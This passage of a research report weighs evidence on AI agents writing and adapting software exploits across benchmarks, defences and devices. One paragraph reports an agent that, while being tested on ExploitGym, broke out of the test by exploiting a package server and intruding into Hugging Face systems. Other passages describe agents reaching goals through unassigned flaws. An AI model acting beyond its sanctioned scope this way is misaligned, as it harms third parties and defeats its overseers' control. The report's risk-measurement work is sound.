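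In 2026 Forescout repeated the four tasks with eight newer models, working as agents without help. All eight found both flaws. Four wrote the easier exploit, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also wrote the harder one. Three of the other four only crashed the program in the easier task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused to try. If Forescout had counted a crash as an exploit, seven models would have passed the easier task instead of four.

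The improvement is large, but the failure rates for the two years aren't directly comparable. Forescout picked the 2026 models partly because their predecessors had done well, which makes progress look faster. The 2025 models had a person to correct their mistakes, which makes progress look slower. The exercises were also public in both years.

The 2026 study also tested models without requiring them to prove their claims. Forescout asked the same eight models to find a critical flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. In 28 of the 40 runs, the model reported flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit as described. Only five runs found a suitable one. Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits, was wrong in all five of its runs. Forescout then used a more elaborate system on a newer version of OpenNDS and ended up with six candidate flaws.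 Only two were left after another agent tried to trigger them on a running copy.

Fake exploits also reach the public. After a serious flaw known as React2Shell was disclosed in December 2025, people rushed to post exploits for it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Within about a week, VulnCheck, which reviews such exploits by hand, had approved 128 and blocked 127. The first ones posted were almost all useless AI-generated code, until someone published a working example and others began to build on it. Overall, VulnCheck (2026) accepted about 45% of new GitHub exploits in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. Many of the rejects were never meant to be exploits, so these rates don't measure how often AI-written exploits fail.

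Invalid exploits can still do some harm. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) describes security engineers spending hours on code that never worked, and warns that detection rules based on such code may miss real attacks.

### From a success count to an estimate

How much false successes inflate a result depends on how often the agent really succeeds. Suppose it solves a share s of the tasks, and the test recognises every real success but also passes a share f of the failed attempts. The measured success rate is then

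m = s + (1 − s)f.

If f is 10% and the agent solves 60% of the tasks, the measured rate is 64%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the agent solves only 5%, the measured rate is 14.5%, almost three times the true rate. A test that wrongly accepts a few failed attempts can therefore be very misleading on hard targets even if it is reasonably accurate on easy ones.

The 71.5% figure can't be applied to other studies as the share of AI-written exploits that are fake, because PoC-Gym's basic test could be satisfied by a printed message. Most of its false successes would fail a test that requires an unpredictable secret from the real target, since a program that attacks an imitation cannot obtain that secret. Wang and colleagues and Lee and Brumley use checks of this kind. Their counts could still be somewhat too high, but they seem unlikely to be off by a factor of three.

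Estimates of brittleness should include only exploits that worked on the original machine. If an agent claims 100 exploits for one machine, 60 work there, and 30 of those work unchanged on a second machine, the transfer rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Someone who counts the 40 false successes as brittle exploits will get 30%. If they apply that rate to 60 exploits from a test that has already removed false successes, they will expect 18 to work on the second machine instead of 30, because they have discounted for false successes twice.

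An attacker with a brittle exploit can try to adapt it, which may take little work, but an attacker with a fake has to start again. Better checks would reduce the number of fakes in published results without making any attacker weaker, whereas making real exploits less likely to transfer would reduce the number of machines an attacker could get into.

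## What happens when standard defences are switched on

A real exploit may work only because the test machine's defences were off. ExploitGym gives the most direct evidence of how often this happens, because Wang and colleagues gave AI agents the same tasks with defences off and then on. ExploitBench kept the defences on throughout, while Anthropic's best-known Firefox test left most of them out.

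### The same tasks with and without defences

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has one two-hour attempt and can repeatedly send inputs to the target and reset the target to a clean state. It succeeds only if it captures the secret and the AI judge finds that it used the assigned flaw.

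With defences off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The researchers then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with standard defences on. All targets had address randomisation. Ordinary programs also had stack canaries, V8 had its memory sandbox, and the kernel had restrictions on user namespaces, a feature that lets ordinary users reach parts of the kernel otherwise off limits to them. The table shows how many of its solved tasks each model solved again with defences on.

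| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 (23%) | 17 of 38 (45%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 (14%) | 3 of 27 (11%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 21 of 120 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 (6%) |
| Four other models | 0 of 30 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 38 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but the share they stopped varied widely by model. The four weakest models lost all 38 of their successes. GPT-5.4 solved 6% of its tasks again, and GPT-5.5, released about seven weeks later, solved 18%. A discount for defences based on GPT-5.4's results would have been too high for GPT-5.5.

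The pattern across types of software is less clear. Mythos Preview did best on V8, where GPT-5.5 did worst, and GPT-5.5 did best on the kernel. But three successes in 12 on the kernel give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%, which is too wide to show whether kernel defences are stronger or weaker than the others.

Wang and colleagues also report that, with defences on, the models solved a total of 37 tasks on ordinary programs, 20 on V8 and 12 on the kernel. These totals count a task once for each model that solved it.

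### What the 29% measures

With the defences on, the researchers ran Mythos Preview again instead of copying its old exploits across, so it was free to write different ones. The result of 45 out of 157 (29%) therefore shows how often the agent could adapt an exploit or write a new one, not how many of its original exploits would still work. Probably far fewer of the originals would have worked unchanged, because an exploit written without address randomisation can rely on fixed addresses.

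Not all of the 71% that disappeared can be put down to the defences either. Agents don't solve the same tasks every time, and the researchers usually gave each model only one attempt per task in each setting. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and switching on the defences makes no difference. It will solve about 50 tasks the first time. If the researchers rerun only those 50, it will solve about 25 of them, and the defences will appear to have stopped half the exploits. The agent would also have solved about 25 of the 50 tasks it failed the first time, but the rerun leaves those out.

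More generally, let aᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task i with defences off, and bᵢ its chance with them on. If the two runs are independent, the expected results give

survival rate = Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ Σaᵢ,

whereas the number needed for a risk estimate is usually

success with defences on ÷ success with defences off = Σbᵢ ÷ Σaᵢ.

Since aᵢ is never more than 1, the survival rate can't be higher than the second ratio. It will be lower if the agent can solve any task with defences on that it sometimes fails with them off. So the 29% probably exaggerates the effect of the defences.

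To measure how much of the loss was due to luck, the researchers would have had to repeat the solved tasks with defences still off. ExploitBench allows a rough estimate. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three tries on the flaws it fully exploited there. If its ExploitGym successes were equally repeatable, it would have solved about 105 of the 157 tasks again with defences still off, and the 45 it solved with defences on would be 43% of that. The two tests differ in many ways, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that luck explains some of the loss and not most of it. Luck could explain all of the loss only if fewer than one in three of the original successes were repeatable.

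Some of the loss may also come from the time limit. Mythos Preview's successful runs took 55 minutes on average with defences off. If getting past the defences roughly doubled the work, many runs would have reached the two-hour limit. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within about 30 minutes. They did not report a similar experiment with defences on, which would better show whether the defences stop an agent or only slow it down.

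Without user namespaces, an ordinary user may be unable to reach the faulty kernel code at all. As with the patched copy of sudo, a failure of that kind isn't a sign of brittleness. The published figures show only the combined effect of all the defences for each type of software, so they can't be used to count how many of the lost kernel exploits failed for this reason.

### When the agent finds another way in

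Agents captured the secret much more often than they solved the task. With defences off, Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, 69 of them without using the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured nearly as many (210), 90 of them without using the assigned flaw.

The split depends on the AI judges, which seem to have been accurate. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two exploits for unrelated flaws. Only the Claude judge reviewed Mythos Preview's runs, so the count of 157 exploits may be slightly too high. At the Claude judge's error rate on the 58 runs, about five of those exploits would have used an unrelated flaw.

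The agent often came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and looked for another, for example by reading more of the source code. Excluding these successes makes sense when measuring how serious a particular flaw is, but an attacker would be happy to use whichever flaw was easiest.

The figure of 226 may be too high for some risk estimates. The test programs are old versions, which may contain many flaws that their developers have since fixed, and an agent may remember some of them from its training data. A machine that is missing only the latest update has fewer other flaws to exploit. On the other hand, the 45 successes with defences on leave out some ways in that an attacker might have had, because the rerun covered only tasks that agents had solved through the assigned flaw and skipped those where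 they had got in only by another route.

An agent may look for another route outside the test itself, as one did in July 2026. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. While trying to solve the benchmark, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A score based only on assigned flaws would not have counted either attack.

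### A browser engine with its defences on

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench tests agents on 41 flaws in the V8 engine, using default release builds with the memory sandbox, address randomisation and stack canaries all on. The agent sees the fix but gets no input that triggers the flaw, which is the reverse of ExploitGym. The agent has 300 turns, each with some thinking and one action, and the main results count the best of three tries.

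Besides freezing the software at one date, Lee and Brumley grade submissions on separate copies of V8 that the agent can't change. The grader runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout and new random values each time. A submission must pass all three runs to get credit for a step such as reading protected memory. A review of 615 of the agents' attempts found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none of them earned credit that way. Some of the addresses were guesses that had presumably never worked. Others were correct in one run and wrong in the next, a small example of how exploits can be brittle even when the software hasn't changed.

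The requirement that an exploit pass three runs in a row is less strict than it sounds, because agents can submit as often as their turns allow. An exploit that works 70% of the time has about a 34% chance of passing three independent runs, but if the agent submits it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is over 98%. The rule still rejects exploits that depend on one memory layout. Lee and Brumley don't test reliability on uncertain builds, and they warn against treating the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

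Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool, and the public leaderboard later listed two. When the test software added automatic prompts to keep going or wrap up, Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21 different flaws across the two versions of the test.

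The steps below full success show where the other models stopped. All eight could reach the faulty code on nearly every flaw, and five gained some control inside V8's memory sandbox. Those five did so in 54 cases combined, but got control outside the sandbox in only two of them. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and got beyond it on 21. The sandbox was clearly a major obstacle for the public models of spring 2026, but ExploitBench has no results with it switched off, so we can't tell how many more exploits they would have completed without it.

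More turns might not have helped the public models much. Lee and Brumley found that these models often stalled with plenty of turns left, and concluded that the models' reasoning was the main limit.

Mythos Preview did better on V8 flaws in ExploitBench with defences on than in ExploitGym with defences off. It exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench. In ExploitGym it solved 38 of the 185 V8 tasks (21%) with defences off, and 17 of those 38 again with defences on. It had three tries and the fix in ExploitBench, where the flaws came from a public tracker of V8 exploits. Many of the flaws in ExploitGym came from automated testing, which often finds crashes that are hard to turn into an attack. Differences like these can evidently matter more than the defences, so we can learn almost nothing about what the defences do by comparing a defended score from one benchmark with an undefended score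 from another.

ExploitBench also leaves out Chrome's outer sandbox, which surrounds the V8 process and is separate from the sandbox inside V8. The benchmark's top grade means control of the V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over a single browser tab. An attacker who wants to control the whole computer still has to escape the outer sandbox.

### Anthropic's Firefox test

The 181 Firefox exploits Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview came from 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash. Each trial ran in a container with Firefox's JavaScript engine and a program imitating the part of Firefox 147 that handles web pages. The task was to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript in a web page should never be able to do. Mythos Preview gained full code execution in 72.4% of trials, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6, in line with Anthropic's earlier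 finding that that model almost never wrote exploits by itself.

The browser's process sandbox and other extra defences were missing, so a working exploit would at best have given an attacker control of the process handling a web page. Also, 181 is the number of successful trials, not the number of different flaws.

Unlike ExploitGym, the Firefox test has no matching run with the defences on, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate. ExploitGym's 29% doesn't carry over, because it comes from different software and the defences tested didn't include a browser's process sandbox. The Firefox result is still good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting Firefox with the defences off, since both models faced the same target.

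### What newer models changed

The gap between Mythos Preview and the public models soon closed. By June 2026, OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 100% for the new model, 78.5% for Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

These percentages can include partial credit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a flaw counts in full if any of five tries achieves code execution, and otherwise earns credit for the steps completed. Astra's 100% therefore means it achieved code execution on all 41 flaws, but Sol's 78.5% doesn't mean it fully exploited 78.5% of them. The public leaderboard instead reports the average share of steps completed across tries, according to Epoch AI. Mythos Preview's early average there was 9.55 out of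 16 steps, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. That average is equivalent to 60%, although the model had fully exploited 44% of the flaws.

OpenAI also suspects that Astra's score is too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the following year, and used that to run its code. Mythos Preview had written its unusually reliable exploit for the flaw Astra had been assigned. ExploitBench's automatic checks can prove that an agent ran its own code, but not which flaw it used.

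OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The agents had to run code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, and that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

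The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the flaws were different and the targets included real Chrome releases. The scoring was probably different too. The 100% came from the best of five tries, while the 39% must be some kind of average, since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number. The 39% is still the better number for estimating what Astra can do with a newly published flaw, because the model couldn't have seen the answers.

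Scores on ExploitGym have risen since May, when Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%. OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for Sol, 30.4% for a later Mythos model and 22.0% for Opus 5. The newer tests of OpenAI's models used 869 of the tasks, kept the agents offline throughout and dropped the time limit, so the improvement isn't due only to better models. OpenAI published no separate scores with defences on, so nobody can calculate a survival rate for Astra from these results, and the earlier figure of 29% may be badly out of date.

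### Barriers or delays

OpenAI's test of recent flaws offers a little evidence that a bigger budget helps when the defences stay on. Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits, which shows that the smaller budget caused some of its failures. Sol still failed most of the time with fewer limits, and the test doesn't show that its score would keep rising with a larger budget.

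In a longer experiment, OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Astra had the source code, web access and as many as 64 helper agents, and the experts were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the build it had used lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the finished exploit could run commands on the computer once the browser opened a file.

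This is the clearest published case of an agent adapting an exploit to missing browser defences. The original exploit evidently wasn't enough for the stable release, so anyone who had tested only whether it transferred would have recorded a failure. For an attacker with the same model and half a day to spare, the failure would have meant a delay. But it is a single success on one browser, and we don't know how often such an attempt would fail. Nor do we know which defences were missing, because OpenAI withheld the details to protect users of unpatched software. (The Android exploits in *Aftershock* also worked against a phone's production defences.)

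The strongest evidence that some defences still work comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

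That seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different targets, gave the model different amounts of time or meant different things by "hardened", but they haven't published enough to tell. Giving Astra the same fully hardened targets for several times as long would show more clearly than any result so far whether those defences are barriers.

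## Moving a working exploit to another version or device

Attackers' targets will often run a different version from the one they practised on. OpenAI's Astra took 12 hours to adapt its browser exploit to the official release, but that was one attempt on one browser. The most direct evidence on how often adaptation works, and what it costs, comes from Shehada and Qian's Android study of November 2026. Their agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered 38 vulnerabilities on virtual Android devices and wrote verified exploits for 17 of them. The researchers measured how reliable the 17 exploits were, then had the agent adapt all 17 to other kernel versions and nine to real phones.

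### How reliable the exploits were to begin with

The researchers ran each exploit ten times on the kernel version it was built for, starting from a clean virtual device each time.

| Successes in ten runs | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

After some repairs, the median exploit worked nine times in ten, and 143 of the 170 runs (84%) succeeded. Five of the 17 exploits had at first worked less than 80% of the time, so the researchers asked the agent to make them more reliable, without telling it how. The repairs cost $606 in total and left two exploits below 80%. The median was already 90% before them. One exploit went from four successes in ten to ten in ten for less than $8, while another still worked only three times in ten after $305 of repairs.

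### Adapting them to other kernels

Google maintains several parallel lines of the Android kernel, called branches. The agent adapted each exploit twice, once to the newest vulnerable version on the same branch and once to a version on a neighbouring branch. It had the new kernel's source code, a virtual device to practise on, and all its files from writing the original exploit. All 34 adaptations passed the same independent check as the originals.

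| Task | Median cost | Mean cost | Total for 17 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the original exploit | $321 | $382 | $6,488 |
| Adapting it to a newer version on the same branch | $11.59 | $65 | $1,097 |
| Adapting it to a neighbouring branch | $32.51 | $183 | $3,106 |

The median cost of adapting an exploit was 4% of the median cost of writing one when the branch stayed the same, and 10% when it changed. The corresponding figures for mean costs were 17% and 48%.

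The means are so much higher because a few adaptations were very expensive. Of the 17 adaptations to a neighbouring branch, ten cost less than $40 each, but six cost between $292 and $838 and account for 91% of the total cost. The cheap ones mostly needed small updates to match the new kernel's memory layout. In the expensive ones, the new kernel typically lacked something the exploit relied on or managed memory differently, so the agent had to redesign part of the exploit.

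The right average to use depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who needs every exploit to work on every kernel has to pay for all the adaptations, so the mean is the right figure. Someone who has several exploits and needs only one to work on a new phone can start adapting them all and stop when the first one succeeds, which might cost even less than the median.

The medians fit the earlier picture of a hundred slightly different targets needing one hard search and 99 easy ones. Judging by the means, though, exploits for a hundred targets that differ as much as neighbouring Android branches would cost about $18,500, compared with $38,200 for writing each from scratch, a saving of about half rather than 90%. Adapting Astra's browser exploit took 41% as long as writing it, which also fits the smaller saving.

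Adaptation looks cheaper again if the alternative is to find and exploit a different vulnerability. The agent failed to produce a verified exploit for 21 of the 38 vulnerabilities it triggered, but none of its adaptations failed. An attacker choosing between the two should therefore compare the $183 for adaptation with the $1,692 that each new exploit cost, including failures and screening.

The two median costs are also less informative than they look. Both come from the same exploit, whose two adaptations targeted an identical kernel, so the agent did the same job twice, for $11.59 one time and $32.51 the other. Leaving that exploit out barely changes the medians, which become about $11 and $34, but the difference between its two costs shows how much the cost of a single adaptation can vary by chance. For five of the 17 exploits, staying on the same branch cost more than moving to a neighbouring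 one.

The perfect success rate also depended on a generous budget. We can use the cost of each adaptation to work out how many would have finished under a lower limit, assuming the agent would have worked the same way.

| Spending limit per adaptation | Adaptations finished |
|---|---|
| $10 | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| $40 | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| $100 | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| $500 | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| $850 | 34 of 34 (100%) |

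A researcher who stopped each run at $40 would have reported that a third of the exploits couldn't be adapted, even though the same agent could adapt all of them on the same kernels with $850.

### From virtual devices to real phones

The researchers also tried nine of the exploits on real phones, in 14 combinations of exploit, phone model and Android version. The agent succeeded in 12. It adapted all six of the exploits tried on a Pixel 10. On a Pixel 9, it adapted three of the four tried on each of two Android versions. Both failures involved the same exploit, so they are closer to one independent failure than two.

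That exploit had worked ten times out of ten on its original virtual device. The least reliable of the 17 exploits, which had worked only once in ten runs, passed on both phones and on both new kernels. An exploit's reliability on its original device is therefore not a safe guide to whether an agent can adapt it, though there are too few cases to say that reliability and ease of adaptation are unrelated.

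An adapted exploit had to work only once under independent testing, and the agent could revise and resubmit after a failure, so even a very unreliable exploit could pass. Shehada and Qian report no repeated runs of the adapted exploits. An attacker who adapts an exploit that works 90% of the time might end up with one that still works 90% of the time or one that works only 20% of the time, and either would count as a success in the study.

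### Why 34 out of 34 is weaker than it sounds

The agent adapted only exploits that already worked. This stage left out the 21 vulnerabilities it had failed to exploit, which may well include the ones whose exploits would have been hardest to adapt. The 100% success rate therefore applies only when an agent already has a working exploit.

The 34 results also come in pairs, and the two adaptations in each pair share a flaw and most of their code. It is therefore safer to count 17 successes in 17 attempts than 34 independent successes. This widens the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate from about 90–100% to about 80–100%. The interval applies only to similar exploits, adapted by a similar agent with the same help.

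The agent had considerable help, but an attacker who targets Android phones could get most of it, because Android's kernel is open source and anyone can run a virtual Android device or buy a Pixel. The agent was also continuing its own work and had all its notes and test programs, while someone who buys or steals an exploit may get only the finished program.

The study provides little evidence on how often exploits transfer unchanged, because the researchers did not systematically run the original exploits on the new kernels. In three of the 34 adaptations, the agent didn't need to change the exploit's code, which suggests that about 9% of the exploits would have transferred. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the agent was free to edit the exploits and might have made unnecessary changes.

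### Trying the old exploit first

*CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did try exploits unchanged. It started with exploits for 97 known vulnerabilities in Python web software, such as the Django framework. Some of the exploits read data they shouldn't, while others only overload a server. The study then looked at 297 earlier releases of the same software that none of four public databases listed as vulnerable.

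The original exploit worked unchanged on 22 (15%) of the 149 releases confirmed to be vulnerable. It needed some adaptation to work on the other 127.

The 15% is only a rough estimate of how often these exploits transfer. In another 53 releases, the flaw seemed reachable, but neither of the two people who tried could exploit it in the time allowed. If all 53 are vulnerable, the share drops to 11%. Some of the adaptations changed the test machine's software or settings, so the exploit itself may not have needed changing. If nothing else was changed in those cases, the share of exploits that worked unchanged would be 41%.

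Software changes between releases can break web exploits like these, although we might have expected them to transfer better than kernel exploits because they mostly don't depend on where things sit in memory. The most common adaptation, needed in 58 of the 127 cases, was to use a part of the program that had a different name or location in the older release. Another 29 cases needed a different route to the same flaw.

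When an exploit fails on a new target, the target may still be vulnerable. One published exploit overloads Django by giving it text that takes a very long time to process. Django 4.0, which the databases don't list as vulnerable, processed that text in 0.006 seconds, but it took more than seven seconds to process a different text about half as long, aimed at the same routine. Someone who tried only the original exploit could have wrongly concluded that version 4.0 was safe. Debian's sudo led to the opposite mistake, because its version number made a patched program look vulnerable.

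In a pilot with ten of the vulnerabilities, the researchers went back through every available release and adapted exploits to about 62% of the releases immediately before the affected ones, but only 6% of those ten releases back. Most of the releases more than five steps back seemed not to have the flaw at all, so the drop is not clear evidence that exploits become more brittle with distance. Successful adaptations usually took the researchers about 17 minutes, so an attacker with the right skills may not need AI for this kind of work.

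### Agents that often failed to adapt

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues then gave AI agents the 127 cases that needed adaptation, using nine models in each of two agent programs. The agents had the original exploit, the fix, the older release's source code and a working copy to practise on. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands, adapted 74 exploits (58%), and the worst adapted 13 (10%).

These results are much worse than the Android study's, even though a person had already completed each of the 127 adaptations, typically within an hour. Part of the gap arises because these results exclude the easiest cases, the 22 releases where the exploit worked unchanged. Including them raises the best combination's score to 64%.

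The agents also spent little, and some might have succeeded if they had kept going. The experiment cost about $926, or roughly 40 cents per attempt, while the cheapest Android adaptation cost $1.61. The amounts aren't directly comparable, because web software is simpler than a kernel. In about 60% of the best combination's failures, the agent found the right approach but never got the exploit to work. In one attempt with the other agent program, SWE-agent, Opus 4.6 checked the wrong program for its exploit's effect, found none, and concluded that the software wasn't vulnerable.

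Success also depended on the kind of change required. Opus 4.6 adapted around 80% of the exploits that needed a renamed or relocated part of the program, but only about a third of those that needed a new route to the flaw, and no combination adapted more than 38% of that second group. In the Android study, the agent completed even the adaptations that required a redesign, although these were usually more expensive.

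The researchers reran one combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the original exploit or the description of the environment it ran in, and its success rate fell from 50% to 15%. This supports the idea that having a working exploit makes the next one much easier to write, though we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the exploit and how much from losing the description. Each combination had only one attempt at each case, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 45 cases out of 127.

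### A controller that took an expert

Forescout's attempt to move its exploit from one WAGO industrial controller to another, reported in September 2026, went much less smoothly than the Android adaptations. Claude had the old exploit, the new controller's firmware (its built-in software) and the controller itself.

The agent first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One session produced an invalid exploit, and a later one crashed the controller. Getting the controller to run the attacker's code was much harder. The agent spent a long time on wrong explanations for its failures, and several sessions filled the context window before it found the right explanation. The researchers switched to Opus 4.6, told the agent to ask for help when it was unsure, and pointed it to the relevant part of the firmware.

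The agent eventually succeeded. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in tokens. These figures exclude the earlier work of confirming the flaw, and the cost excludes the researcher's time. Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Forescout's laboratory, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously" and needed help with what to exploit and how.

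The port had already worked when the agent disabled the controller. This happened in a new session, while the agent was testing programs that would let an attacker keep controlling the device remotely, so it wasn't a failure to adapt the exploit. Unlike Forescout's agent, the one in the Android study worked on a virtual device and could get a fresh one after a mistake like that.

An expert had to keep stepping in during Forescout's experiment, whereas the Android agent got no advice on how to adapt its exploits. This is a clearer difference than token cost, since Forescout's bill would be the second highest if we added it to the list of 34 Android adaptations, behind one that cost $838. The need for an expert also matters more to an estimate of uplift than a few hundred dollars, because an attacker without the expertise can't buy it with tokens.

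### What could explain the difference

At least four things differed between the two studies.

The Android agent could read the kernel's source code, while Forescout's had to work from compiled firmware. Agents struggle to write exploits without source code. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had only compiled programs and triggered 85 of 100 vulnerabilities, but it wrote working exploits for just six. Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. But agents often fail to turn a crash into an exploit even when they have the source, and the published results don't include the same tasks with source code, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from lacking it.

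Attacking a closed industrial device can be cheap. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Claroty used Sonnet 4.6 on a refrigeration controller with three known vulnerabilities. Starting from firmware that anyone could download, the agent produced a working exploit in about 28 minutes for about $6. A researcher had to correct it once, when it was confidently pursuing the wrong explanation for one of the flaws, and give it a better tool for reading compiled code. The flaws let an attacker get past the login and run commands, so exploiting them didn't require the precise control of memory that Forescout's exploit did. The difficulty of an attack may therefore depend as much on the kind of flaw as on the kind of device.

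The agents also had different amounts of information about why their attempts failed. The Android agent had administrator access to its test device and could read the kernel's logs. Forescout's agent had to infer what was happening from the controller's behaviour, such as how long the controller stayed up after each attempt. Forescout thinks a debugger would probably have made failures easier to diagnose. Real hardware can't fully explain the difference in results, because the Android agent succeeded in most of its attempts on phones, although it still had the source code for those attempts.

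The third difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model than Opus 4.6. There is good evidence that the model matters for adaptation. In *CrossPloit*, changing only the model raised the success rate in OpenHands from 13% to 58%. Opus 4.6 has also needed expert help on a target whose source code is public. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using it to write an exploit for a Linux kernel with strong defences. The agent tried well-known techniques that didn't suit the flaw, and an expert had to tell it which would. This was a new exploit rather than an adaptation, but it suggests that Forescout's researcher might have had to help even if the source code had been available.

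Finally, the Android agent got automatic feedback from an independent checker, which reported whether an exploit had passed and gave a brief reason if it hadn't. The agent could then revise the exploit and resubmit it. Forescout's agent could tell when the controller had crashed, but it relied partly on the researcher to recognise when an explanation was unproductive. An agent that can't tell whether it is making progress may spend a large budget on an approach that won't work.

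The newer model and better visibility into failures probably each account for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from two studies in which all four factors changed together. The studies also differed in other ways, such as who wrote the original exploit and how similar the two targets were.

Researchers could most easily start to separate these explanations on the virtual Android devices, which they can copy and reset. They could repeat the 34 adaptations with an older model, then return to the newer model and withhold the source code, debugging access and automatic checker one at a time. If the success rate stayed near 100% without source code but fell sharply with the older model, Forescout's result would reflect the models of early 2026 more than it reflects industrial controllers.

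## Whether human-written exploits travel better

Human-written exploits also break when the target changes, for many of the same reasons. If they break as often as AI-written ones, brittleness is no reason to lower an estimate of uplift. The evidence comes from experts' accounts of their own phone exploits and from studies that tried hundreds of public exploits on versions and machines other than those they were written for.

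### Experts moving their own exploits

Project Zero, Google's security research team, had an attack that combined two exploits to take full control of a Pixel 9 without its owner doing anything. In 2026 the team described what it took to get the same result on a Pixel 10.

The first exploit attacked an audio decoder made by Dolby. Most changes were routine updates to memory locations, because the Pixel 10 had a different version of the decoder. One change was harder because the Pixel 10 replaces stack canaries with another defence, so some code the exploit relied on was missing. The researchers found a substitute by trial and error. They wished they had kept better notes on which parts of the original exploit depended on the version.

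The researchers couldn't move the second exploit to the Pixel 10. It used a flaw in a driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware, and the Pixel 10 doesn't include that driver. They turned to the driver for the phone's video chip, apparently written by the same developers, and found a serious flaw in two hours. They wrote a full exploit in less than a day. They describe the flaw as exceptionally simple to exploit, so replacing a lost exploit will usually take longer.

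A tester who copied both exploits to the Pixel 10 unchanged would probably have recorded two failures, and one who allowed adaptation would have recorded one success and one failure. The researchers still ended up with a working exploit for each stage of the attack, because they could look for a new flaw when the old one was missing.

In *OEMpocalypse Now* (2026), Lukas Maar, a researcher at the security company Calif, describes attacks planned from the start to be portable. They begin in an ordinary Android app and take full control of the phone. They use flaws in code that phone makers add to Android, because a maker tends to ship the same code on many models, regardless of the chip. One component, which handles memory, ran unchanged on kernel versions 5.15 to 6.12.

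Maar developed the Samsung attack on a Galaxy S23 that had been opened up for debugging, then ported it "blindly" to two locked Galaxy S26 models with a much newer kernel and different chips. This is some evidence that an attacker can adapt an exploit without seeing inside the target, although Maar could still test attempts on the phones in private.

The attacks were only partly portable. The Samsung attack does nothing on a Xiaomi phone, so covering three groups of phone makers took three separate attacks. Each two-stage attack needs at least two unpatched flaws, and fixing any of them breaks it. Recordings show the attacks succeeding on five locked phones, but not how often they succeed. The Xiaomi attack was shown on only one model. According to Calif, the whole project took a few weeks.

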